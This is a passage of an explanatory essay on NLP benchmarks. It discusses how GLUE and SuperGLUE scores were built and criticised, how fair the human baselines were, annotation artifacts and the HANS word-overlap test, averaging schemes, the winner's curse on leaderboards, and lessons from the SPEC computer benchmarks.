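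Four of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference. The system reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. MNLI, the largest of the four, has three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either.

### Nine tasks and one average

The last two columns of the table give scores from 2019 for people and for BERT, a language model from Google.

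| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | Accuracy | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | Accuracy and F-measure | 83.6 | 87.4 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | Accuracy and F-measure | 70.0 | 80.7 |
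| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | Two correlations | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 393,000 | Accuracy on two test sets | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | Accuracy | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | Accuracy | 93.6 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to, recast as inference | 634 | Accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 |
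| **GLUE score** | | | | **87.1** | **80.5** |

Teams uploaded their systems' answers to a website, which scored them. The organisers held private test labels for four of the datasets, so nobody could tune a system by looking at those labels. If a task had two metrics, the site averaged them to get one score for the task. It then averaged the nine task scores with equal weight, so WNLI's 146 test items counted as much as QQP's 391,000.

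The same score can mean different things on GLUE's nine tasks. CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and on which uninformed guessing scores 0. WNLI is scored by the percentage of correct answers. A program that always gives the most common answer therefore scores 0 on CoLA but 65.1 on WNLI. The average gives both tasks equal weight, and different weights could change how the systems rank.

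### One model for every task

Equal weights gave developers a reason to look for general methods. A perfect MNLI score would have raised BERT's total by only about one and a half points, while a five-point gain on every task would have raised it by five. Wang and colleagues also deliberately included tasks with very little training data, because they expected separate models trained from scratch for each task to do poorly as a result.

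Pretraining was the general method that worked. A neural network first learns from a huge quantity of ordinary text, for instance by guessing hidden words. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on the labelled examples for a particular task. The benefit was greatest where examples were scarce. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy on RTE rose from about 56% when GLUE appeared, little better than chance, to 86.3% by the middle of 2019. One of the systems responsible had trained on all the sentence-pair tasks together, so its RTE answers probably benefited from MNLI's 393,000 examples.

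This was a technical gain because a developer with a few thousand labelled examples could now start from a shared model instead of designing one for the job. GLUE's creators did not invent pretraining, but their rules allowed it. An earlier collection of tests, SentEval, accepted only systems that converted each sentence separately into a list of numbers, and another, decaNLP, prohibited any parts specific to one task. GLUE had neither restriction. Its creators also credit larger models, more computing power and more data for the progress, so the benchmark's contribution is hard to separate. Raji and colleagues criticize GLUE but acknowledge that BERT's developers first effectively demonstrated the model's success on it.

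### How high was the human score?

Systems passed the human score little more than a year after GLUE's release.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2018 | Best of the organisers' own systems | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| Late 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | A version of BERT trained on several tasks together | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | People | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

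The leader in July was ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks. WNLI, a small task, also had an outsized effect on the score. For a long time no system had beaten the 65.1% accuracy of always giving the more common answer. Then researchers found a rule for generating extra training examples, and accuracy jumped to 90.4%. A gain of that size on WNLI adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score, which is more than the leader's 1.3-point margin over people.

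The human figure comes from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired online workers, gave them brief instructions and had them try 20 practice examples per task. Workers who got at least 65% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority answer counted. Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate, which is supported by an earlier test on CoLA where a panel of linguistics PhD students scored 71.3, about five points more than the online workers.

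On QQP, the workers did far worse than BERT, even though people can presumably tell when two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman found that they could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. BERT could learn what the labellers had counted as "the same" from 364,000 examples, while the workers had 20. Counting only items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. When BERT had at most 500 training examples per task, its GLUE score fell to 68.5. So the workers were at a disadvantage partly because they had little practice with how the nine datasets were labelled.

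GLUE had little room left to measure progress, so its makers released SuperGLUE in 2019. They received about 30 proposals from a public call for tasks, discarded those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without special training, and ended up with eight tasks, including versions of RTE and the pronoun puzzles behind WNLI. A program that always gave the most frequent answer scored 47.1. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, and people scored 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

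By 2023 the human entry had slipped to eighth place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how SuperGLUE's human scores had come about and found the comparison unfair in several ways:

- Systems answered the whole test set, but people answered a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 of 3,245 questions.
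- On most tasks the human score was a majority vote of several workers. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of individual scores, which is usually lower.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for one task nobody had reported it.
- Some of the official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the answer key then gives "true" for the question "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel".

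Testing people on a random sample of questions favours neither people nor machines, but it makes the human score less certain. With 100 questions and a score of 89, chance could easily move the human score by six points in either direction, which is more than the best system's 3.4-point lead on BoolQ. Wrong answers in the key are a worse problem because they can systematically favour machines. If the errors follow a pattern, a system can learn it from the training data, while a careful reader loses the points. The largest machine lead, 7.8 points, was on MultiRC, a reading test where the pay is unknown. For one MultiRC question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong.

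Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that nobody had good evidence for superhuman language understanding. They add that nobody had shown people to be better either, since that would take the same properly controlled comparison. The scores showed only that fine-tuned systems could reproduce these datasets' labels better than lightly trained workers could.

### Answering from half the question

A system might also have reached a high score without doing the task. For MNLI, as for an earlier dataset, SNLI, online workers were shown a premise and asked to write three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that workers in a hurry would fall into habits, and that a program could recognise the label from those habits alone. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking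 to two men on a loading dock. The entailment hypothesis mentions only "at least three people" on the dock. The neutral one explains that the woman wants to support her family, and the contradiction uses "not" to deny that she is taking any money for the sticks.

Workers habitually made a detail vaguer to write something that must be true, added a motive to write something that might be true, and put in "not" to write something false.

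The researchers trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though nobody can properly do the task without the premises. Its only inputs were the words and pairs of words in each hypothesis, plus short runs of letters for MNLI.

| Accuracy | SNLI | MNLI, familiar kinds of text | MNLI, new kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
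| Classifier that saw only the hypothesis | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

In SNLI, the words "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were clues that the label was contradiction, "cat" probably because so many of the original photographs were of dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Other datasets had the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten inference datasets in which models that saw only the hypothesis were more accurate on six than a model that always guessed the most common label.

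Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They retrained three leading inference systems. The best scored 77.0% on the first MNLI test set: 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

That conclusion is plausible, but the split does not prove it. An item can also be easy for legitimate reasons. The researchers point out that the word "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because a dog really is an animal. The score of 64.1% on the hard items is still far above the 35% a system could get without any understanding. To show that a system was using a particular shortcut, someone had to build a test on which that shortcut would fail.

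### HANS and the word-overlap habit

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS. They noticed that in MNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. In the training set, 2,158 examples fit this pattern and 261 break it. A system could do well on such examples by checking for shared words and ignoring their order.

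The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and a system that only compares words gets this right. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but the system still accepts it because the words are the same. Two narrower versions of this shortcut also fail. A system that accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". One that accepts any complete clause would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

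HANS has 30,000 such pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence patterns. The habit gives the right answer in half of the patterns and the wrong one in the other half. Random guessing would score 50% on either half. The researchers tested BERT and three older systems, all trained on MNLI. The systems were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but most accuracies were below 10% when it did not. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI but 0% on the examples that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

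People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from relying on word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT after adding 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to MNLI's training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. A developer watching only the MNLI score would have seen almost no difference between the two versions. BERT had been able to learn that word order matters, but the original MNLI data had too few examples that required it to. However, when the researchers left certain sentence patterns out of the added data, BERT handled some of them correctly and failed completely on others.

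### Can a finite test stand for understanding?

Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE and SuperGLUE have a more basic problem than clues in the data, which is that nobody derived their tasks from a theory of what understanding involves. SuperGLUE's designers collected suggestions and dropped those with licensing problems or awkward formats, while GLUE's designers chose existing datasets that the field already considered challenging. Both benchmarks cover only English and leave out most of how people use context to work out what a speaker means. Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose rooms are arbitrary and whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

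They argue that better tasks would not solve the problem, because no finite dataset can cover unlimited knowledge of the world. A system that does well on all nine tasks has shown that it can do those nine tasks, and calling this "general language understanding" claims more than anyone measured. They would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a specific, clearly limited task, and use other methods, such as error analysis and systematic sets of test sentences, for broader questions.

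The logic is sound, but it applies to every exam, including the ones people take. A finite test can still be evidence of a wider ability if those who pass it also tend to pass other tests they did not prepare for. Researchers can check whether that is true of language models, and the diagnostic sets are a good place to start.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that critics had fallen behind, because papers kept citing the failures of old models as if they were facts about new ones. He is hardly neutral, since he helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, but he also co-authored the study that exposed the clues in MNLI's hypotheses. In a sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained models, none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa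 reached 96%. Scores rose on other tests too. In 2017, researchers inserted misleading sentences into the passages of a reading test, and the best system's F-measure fell from 81 to 39. Two years later, XLNet scored 69 on the same altered passages.

GLUE included a diagnostic set of 1,100 handwritten inference examples, which did not count towards the score. They tested particular features of language, including predicate-argument structure, which MUC-6 had given up testing. In one example, the model must decide whether "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird". A classifier that saw only the hypotheses did no better than chance, so the set lacked the clues that had given away answers in MNLI. In July 2019, as the GLUE score passed the human score, the best result on the diagnostic set was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

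SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set but used two labels instead of three. On that version, with scores multiplied by 100, BERT scored 23 in 2019 and people scored 77. By 2023, Google's PaLM had reached 72.9, nearly closing the gap on a test that didn't count toward the ranking. Vega v2, then in first place, scored −0.4 on the same test. It scored a perfect 100 on a second unranked test, which checks whether a system's answer changes with the gender of a pronoun. A program that gives the same answer to every question would get almost exactly those two results, so Vega v2's developers had probably never set it up for the diagnostics.

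Newer models have also improved on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it. It scored 82%, above the online workers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%. A BERT model that they fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52%.

The habit can still return when developers fine-tune on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model, both much newer designs than BERT, learned from a small part of MNLI. They got only 39.2% and 45.1% right on the HANS items where the hypothesis did not follow, less than the 50% expected from guessing. *UNMASK* (2026) finds BERT itself as weak as before, with 84.6% on MNLI and about 10% on the word-overlap items where the answer is not entailment, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. These results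 fit McCoy and colleagues' 2019 explanation that the training data is mostly at fault.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models in November 2026, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to judge, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

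$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{score without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal score} - \text{chance}}$$

OLMo 3 32B normally scores 89.3% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. Without the nouns, it still scored between 72% and 73%, which gives an R of 70. Across the eight models, R on MNLI ranged from 36 to 70. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models, R was only 14 to 29 for the seven models that answered without reasoning first.

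The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule that out, the researchers made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the items in MNLI's style. When they removed everything except nouns and verbs, including words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested this way did better on the other items. Memorisation cannot explain that pattern, because no model had seen any of the sentences.

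With the sentences intact, however, the models scored 93% to 98% on the 148 items that avoided the clues. These items were probably easier than ordinary text, since the researchers kept only those on which their volunteers agreed with the intended label, and most items had only one volunteer checking them. Even so, no system that depended on MNLI's clues could have scored so high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that current models can draw the inference without clues, but that an MNLI score cannot show whether they did.

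## What information is lost when performance becomes one number?

A leaderboard leaves out more than how a model reached its answers. Information is lost at five points between a system's behaviour and its rank. Suppose a railway company is testing programs that answer passengers' questions about refunds.

| Step | What remains | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to output | The final answer | How long the program took, what it cost, what it asked the passenger |
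| Output to mark | Right or wrong | What the mistake was and how much harm it would do |
| Marks to task score | The share of right answers | Which questions the program got wrong |
| Task scores to average | One number | What the program is good and bad at |
| Average to rank | A position | The size of the lead, and whether it could be luck |

Nobody can say exactly how much the first two steps discard, because there is no complete list of what a passenger might care about. Designers can restore a little of what is lost, as the ATIS organisers did when they counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer. The later steps are arithmetic, so their losses are easier to examine.

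### From marks to a task score

If a program scores 50 on a test of 100 questions, the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers that could lie behind the score is

$$\binom{100}{50} = \frac{100!}{50! \times 50!} \approx 10^{29}$$

The total is enough if the questions are a random sample of what passengers ask and the company only wants to predict what share the program will get right next month. Knowing which 50 it got right would not improve that prediction.

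The pattern of mistakes matters when the company can act on it. If all 50 mistakes are about tickets bought abroad, staff could answer those questions and leave the rest to the program. They couldn't do this if the mistakes were scattered across many topics.

The pattern of right answers also matters when comparing two programs. Suppose one answers 50 questions correctly and the other 55. If the higher-scoring program got the same 50 right plus five more, it was right on all five questions where the two differed, and a split that one-sided would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. If they share only 25 right answers, the scores are still 50 and 55, but the higher-scoring program was right alone 30 times and the other 25 times. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time.

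The F-measure combines two kinds of mistake that people often want to measure separately. For example, two systems might look for the 100 names in a set of documents.

| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Names marked | 50 | 100 |
| Correct | 45 | 60 |
| Wrongly marked | 5 | 40 |
| Missed | 55 | 40 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% |
| Recall | 45% | 60% |
| F-measure | 60% | 60% |

A court that must remove witnesses' names before publishing documents would prefer the bold system because it misses fewer names. A newspaper that automatically links names to profile pages would prefer the cautious one, which would create five bad links instead of 40. Each could choose by looking at precision and recall together, but not from the F-measure alone.

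Researchers often publish only one metric. *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2022) studied 32,209 results from 3,867 machine learning papers, as recorded in July 2020 by the website Papers with Code. Of the 491 datasets with language-specific metrics, a category that excludes general ones such as accuracy, 61.1% used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In 80.2% of those cases, BLEU appeared alone. ROUGE, a family of similar measures designed for summaries, appeared on 23.2% of the datasets. METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and usually agrees better with human judges than BLEU does, appeared on 7.9%. BERTScore, a 2019 metric that compares meanings using BERT, did not appear at all.

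It was often unclear even which metric a paper had reported. Blagec and colleagues reduced the website's 812 metric names to 187 distinct metrics, and they could not identify a metric behind 271 of the names. ROUGE has several variants, each with its own precision, recall and F-measure, yet many results are labeled only "ROUGE".

The 80.2% figure may be somewhat too high, because the volunteers and software that filled in the website's tables could have left out papers' secondary results. But Blagec and colleagues cite a separate study of machine translation, which found that 82.1% of papers reported BLEU as their only metric. The data show what researchers did when better metrics already existed, but they predate chat models, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

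### Easy and hard questions

A task score also depends on how many questions are easy. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a mostly easy test will show almost no gap between them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., October 2026) proves a limit on how misleading this effect can be.

They place every question on a scale from 0, the easiest, to 1, the hardest. One model's lead over another can vary along this scale. Its lead on the benchmark is the average over the benchmark's questions, and the lead that matters to a user is the average over the questions that user will ask. The theorem states that

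$$|\text{lead on the benchmark} - \text{lead for the user}| \leq L \times W$$

Here L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the user's. If the lead on the user's questions is larger than L × W, the benchmark is certain to rank the two models correctly.

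Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on the easiest questions (difficulty 0) and loses by 20 on the hardest (difficulty 1), with the gap changing linearly in between. L is then 30 points. On a benchmark with an average difficulty of 0.25, A leads by 2.5 points. A user's questions are similar but each is harder by 0.25, so their average difficulty is 0.5 and B leads by 5 points. W is 0.25, so the limit, L × W, is 7.5 points, which is exactly the swing from A's lead to B's. If B had led by more than 7.5 points for the user, the benchmark could not have put A first.

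Sun and colleagues then measured W for 25 benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability at the same time. A question that strong models fail counts as harder than one that only weak models fail. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models of very different sizes and up to 32 attempts per question. Since they did not know what any particular user would ask, they compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty from easy to hard.

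W was at least 0.10 for ten of the benchmarks. It was highest for ScienceQA, at 0.178, and was 0.164 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If L were 30 points, the W for MATH-500 would allow a distortion of about five points, far more than the margin at the top of many leaderboards.

These figures show how much room there is for a wrong ranking, but not which rankings, if any, are wrong. L is different for every pair of models. An even spread is also a neutral default that may not suit any particular user. Passengers mostly ask a railway easy questions, so a mostly easy benchmark might suit the railway better.

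A benchmark can also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty where it has no problems. AIME24, a benchmark of 30 competition mathematics problems, has five gaps that together cover half its difficulty range. A model could improve a great deal on problems of the difficulty missing from one of these gaps while its score hardly moved. Sun and colleagues prove that no number of repeated tests can guarantee detecting an improvement that is no wider than the largest gap. Small benchmarks naturally have wider gaps, but even HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has one that covers 16.5% of its difficulty range.

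### From task scores to an average

Benchmarks such as GLUE average several task scores, and the choice of average can change which model ranks first. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, so it penalises uneven results.

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | 69 |
| Task 2 | 45 | 69 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 69 |
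| Geometric mean | 65 | 69 |

The right mean depends on the work. If a company's requests are split evenly between the two kinds, the specialist will get 70% right and the all-rounder 69%, so the arithmetic mean ranks the better system first. In other work, each job has two stages, such as finding a document and then summarising it, and fails if either stage fails. If success at one stage does not affect the other, the specialist completes 0.95 × 0.45, or 43%, of its jobs, and the all-rounder 0.69 × 0.69, or 48%. The geometric mean puts systems in the same order as this product.

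Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated the GLUE and SuperGLUE rankings with the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. They reported that humans rose from 16th to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. If so, the announcements of superhuman performance depended on a poor choice of average.

Shavrina and Malykh's recalculation was faulty. In a furious blog post, *Start with Nonsense, Fabricate the Data?*, Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2021) worked out how they got their figures. On GLUE, the new averages for machines included an 11th score, lower than the rest, but the new average for people did not. On SuperGLUE, the old average covered the eight ranked tasks, but the new ones also covered the two unranked diagnostic sets. Their SuperGLUE table gives the following results when each comparison covers the same tasks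 for people and machines.

| Tasks in the average | People, arithmetic | DeBERTa, arithmetic | People, geometric | DeBERTa, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight ranked tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Those eight and the two diagnostic sets | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| The eight without MultiRC | 93.1 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.1 |

Changing the tasks reverses the order here, but changing the mean never does. On the eight ranked tasks, the geometric mean increases DeBERTa's lead. The row without MultiRC is based on a criticism by John Mashey, the SPEC founder, which Church and Omar Alonso reported in 2024. Mashey noticed that people beat the leading machines on four of the eight tasks and that the machines' overall lead depended on an outlying result on MultiRC, the reading test with known faults in its answer key.

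Other studies of re-ranking also suggest that the selection of tasks matters more than the formula for combining their scores, at least for first place. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) replaced GLUE's arithmetic mean with seven other rules, five of them from elections, and applied them to 30 systems. One was the Borda count, which gives each system points for its position on each task. All seven rules kept the same system in first place, and the top seven under each rule included at least six of the original top seven.

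*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared 55 models on SuperGLUE and found that the top five could change greatly depending on which tasks were included. The average Kendall correlation between the ranking on one task and the overall ranking was 0.648. Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, a single task and the overall score therefore agreed on about 82% of pairs on average. Models that did badly on most tasks generally stayed out of the top five whichever tasks were selected, so the overall score was much more reliable for rejecting weak models than for choosing among strong ones.

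Some researchers propose combining systems' rankings on each task instead of their scores. *What are the best systems?* (2022) tested this on GLUE and other benchmarks, drawing random subsets of the tasks 100 times. The combined ranking changed less than a ranking by mean score when tasks were added or removed. This stability is an advantage, but rankings discard the margins between systems, so a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 30.

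Counting wins can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

Chat leaderboards, which rank models by wins over one another, discard margins too. Levtsov and Ustalov tested how such a ranking responds to rare but serious mistakes. They took the output of systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone and added long random strings to 5% of it. Two metrics based on the number of changes needed to correct a text moved the altered systems towards the bottom. The ranking by wins hardly changed, because a ruined answer counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse answer does. Levtsov and Ustalov see this partly as a strength, because a promising system can survive a few bad failures. It would be a weakness for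 a hospital or a bank, where one nonsensical answer in 20 would rule a system out.

### From an average to a rank

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and the formula, the top score would probably be too high. If ten models that would each get 75% right in the long run take a 500-question test, luck typically moves each score up or down by about two points. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the highest of the ten scores will average about 78%. Each score is a fair estimate by itself, but choosing the highest also selects for good luck. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auction theory.

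Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks in November 2026. Their method, a form of bootstrap, uses the questions already in a benchmark to imitate what would happen with new ones:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions, allowing repeats. For a benchmark of 500 questions, the sample has 268.
2. Rank all the models again on this sample.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark. The difference is mostly luck.
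4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and shrink the result to allow for the full benchmark being larger than the samples.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because, when several models are almost equal, some of the small gaps between their published scores are due to luck. With full-sized samples, those gaps would count as partly real. Smaller samples vary enough by chance to outweigh them.

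Xu and colleagues also recorded how often each model took each position and put models into the same tier when their likely positions overlapped. The table shows five of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Systems | Top score | After correction | Systems in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
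| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| WildBench v2 (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |

The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one system in the top tier. In February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the system listed third came first in 26.4%.

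To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, chose a winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction, and the average error was 0.73 points after it. This is good evidence that the effect is real and that the correction removes most of it, though they warn that the method can overcorrect. The method also accounts only for chance in which questions a benchmark contains. It doesn't address whether a model saw the answers during training or whether the questions resemble work that people do.

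The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, usually by less than a point, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Each of those seven is weak evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. The year may still have brought progress, because rises that are individually too small to trust can add up to a gain too large to be chance.

Halving the inflation takes a benchmark with about four times as many questions. Correcting for it requires every system's result on every question, because models tend to fail on the same questions and the calculation has to account for that. A leaderboard that publishes only totals doesn't provide enough information to make the correction.

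### When does the loss matter?

School grades and bank balances also leave out nearly everything about what they summarise, and people use both sensibly. The information lost in a score is a reason to object to leaderboards only if it would change someone's decision and that person has no practical way to get it.

Whether the lost information changes a decision depends on who is deciding. A researcher who wants to know if a new method works at all loses little by looking at an average, since weak models rarely do well whichever tasks are chosen. When the gap is as wide as it was in DARPA's second speech contest, a crude total is enough to award a grant. But a company choosing among the 13 systems in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified should probably decide based on price, speed or the kinds of fault each system can repair, and the rank measures none of these.

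Buyers and funders do need rankings, as defenders of leaderboards point out. A funder with one grant has to put one applicant first, and few buyers will study a table of 50 results. But different buyers may need different rankings. The history of SPEC, the computer benchmark, is a good test of whether one number can serve them all.

SPEC began in 1988, when four computer makers agreed on a common set of real programs to use as benchmarks. In Mashey's account, repeated by Church and Alonso, the owner of a Silicon Valley bar was tired of the existing benchmarks and told the engineers to "give me something better I can use". Dixit writes in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that SPEC's members generally agreed that a single number should not represent a whole set of programs, but that "pressures exist that force the development of just such a number."

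The 1989 version of the SPEC benchmark had ten programs. Four mainly did integer arithmetic, as compilers do, and six did calculations with decimals, as in scientific simulation. For each program, SPEC divided the time on an old reference machine, the VAX 780, by the time on the machine being tested. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

The geometric mean suits ratios of this kind, as Fleming and Wallace argued in their 1986 paper *How not to lie with statistics*. Suppose machine A runs two programs in one second and four seconds, while machine B takes two seconds for each. B's speeds relative to A are 0.5 and 2, which have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so B appears 25% faster. But A's speeds relative to B are 2 and 0.5, so A also appears 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 whichever machine is the reference.

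SPEC urged vendors to publish all ten ratios along with the overall figure. The results that Dixit lists for three machines show why.

| Machine | Overall | Integer programs | Decimal programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/970 | 100.3 | 49.3 | 160.9 |
| HP 700-750 | 86.6 | 55.7 | 116.1 |
| SGI Crimson | 70.4 | 60.6 | 77.8 |

On integer programs, the three machines rank in exactly the reverse of their overall order. The IBM would have suited a laboratory running simulations, but a software company that mainly compiled code would have bought the slowest of the three for its work if it had followed the overall figure.

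One program could also distort the overall score. SPEC had included matrix300, which multiplies large tables of numbers, to test a computer's memory. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, new compilers rearranged its calculations so that it hardly needed main memory. A fivefold gain on one program out of ten raises their geometric mean by 17%, even if the other nine run no faster. SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992 and changed many of the other programs. The IBM machine's decimal score on the new set was 93.6. SPEC's members also voted that year to stop combining integer and decimal results, although the overall figure was popular.

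People wanted a single number from SPEC, and Church and Alonso credit SPEC with making it possible to say that processors became about 50,000 times faster over 40 years. They would like language researchers to be able to say something similar about their models. But SPEC's own members came to regard the single number as misleading for buyers, and they could see why because they had kept the separate results behind it.

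It would also be hard to design a language benchmark like SPEC. Every SPEC result is based on running time, which also matters for a buyer's own program. GLUE averages accuracies with correlations, and few customers need a program that judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

The current version, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 benchmarks in four suites, each with its own geometric mean and no overall score. SPEC's rules also limit how vendors can quote results. For example, anyone who compares machines' idle power must print the maximum power and the baseline speed and energy scores close by. Even a single suite's average can hide differences between programs. When ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, ran one integer suite unofficially, the processor core with the highest average had more mixed results on the individual programs. SPEC tells buyers that the ideal test would be their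 own program with their own data, but concedes that running it on many machines is often impractical.

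## Why does competing for rank change which models are built?

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use some simple economics to argue that leaderboards lead developers to build language models for the score, so the models some users need may not get built. The same problem can arise with computers. A company that buys the wrong computer because of a single score can buy a different one next year, but if the manufacturers have all been building for that score, the machine it needs may not exist.

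### What a leaderboard rewards

Economists call the benefit that a consumer gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a leaderboard as if it were a consumer too. They admit that this is unorthodox, since a leaderboard is inanimate, but it lets them compare what a ranking rewards with what people who use models need:

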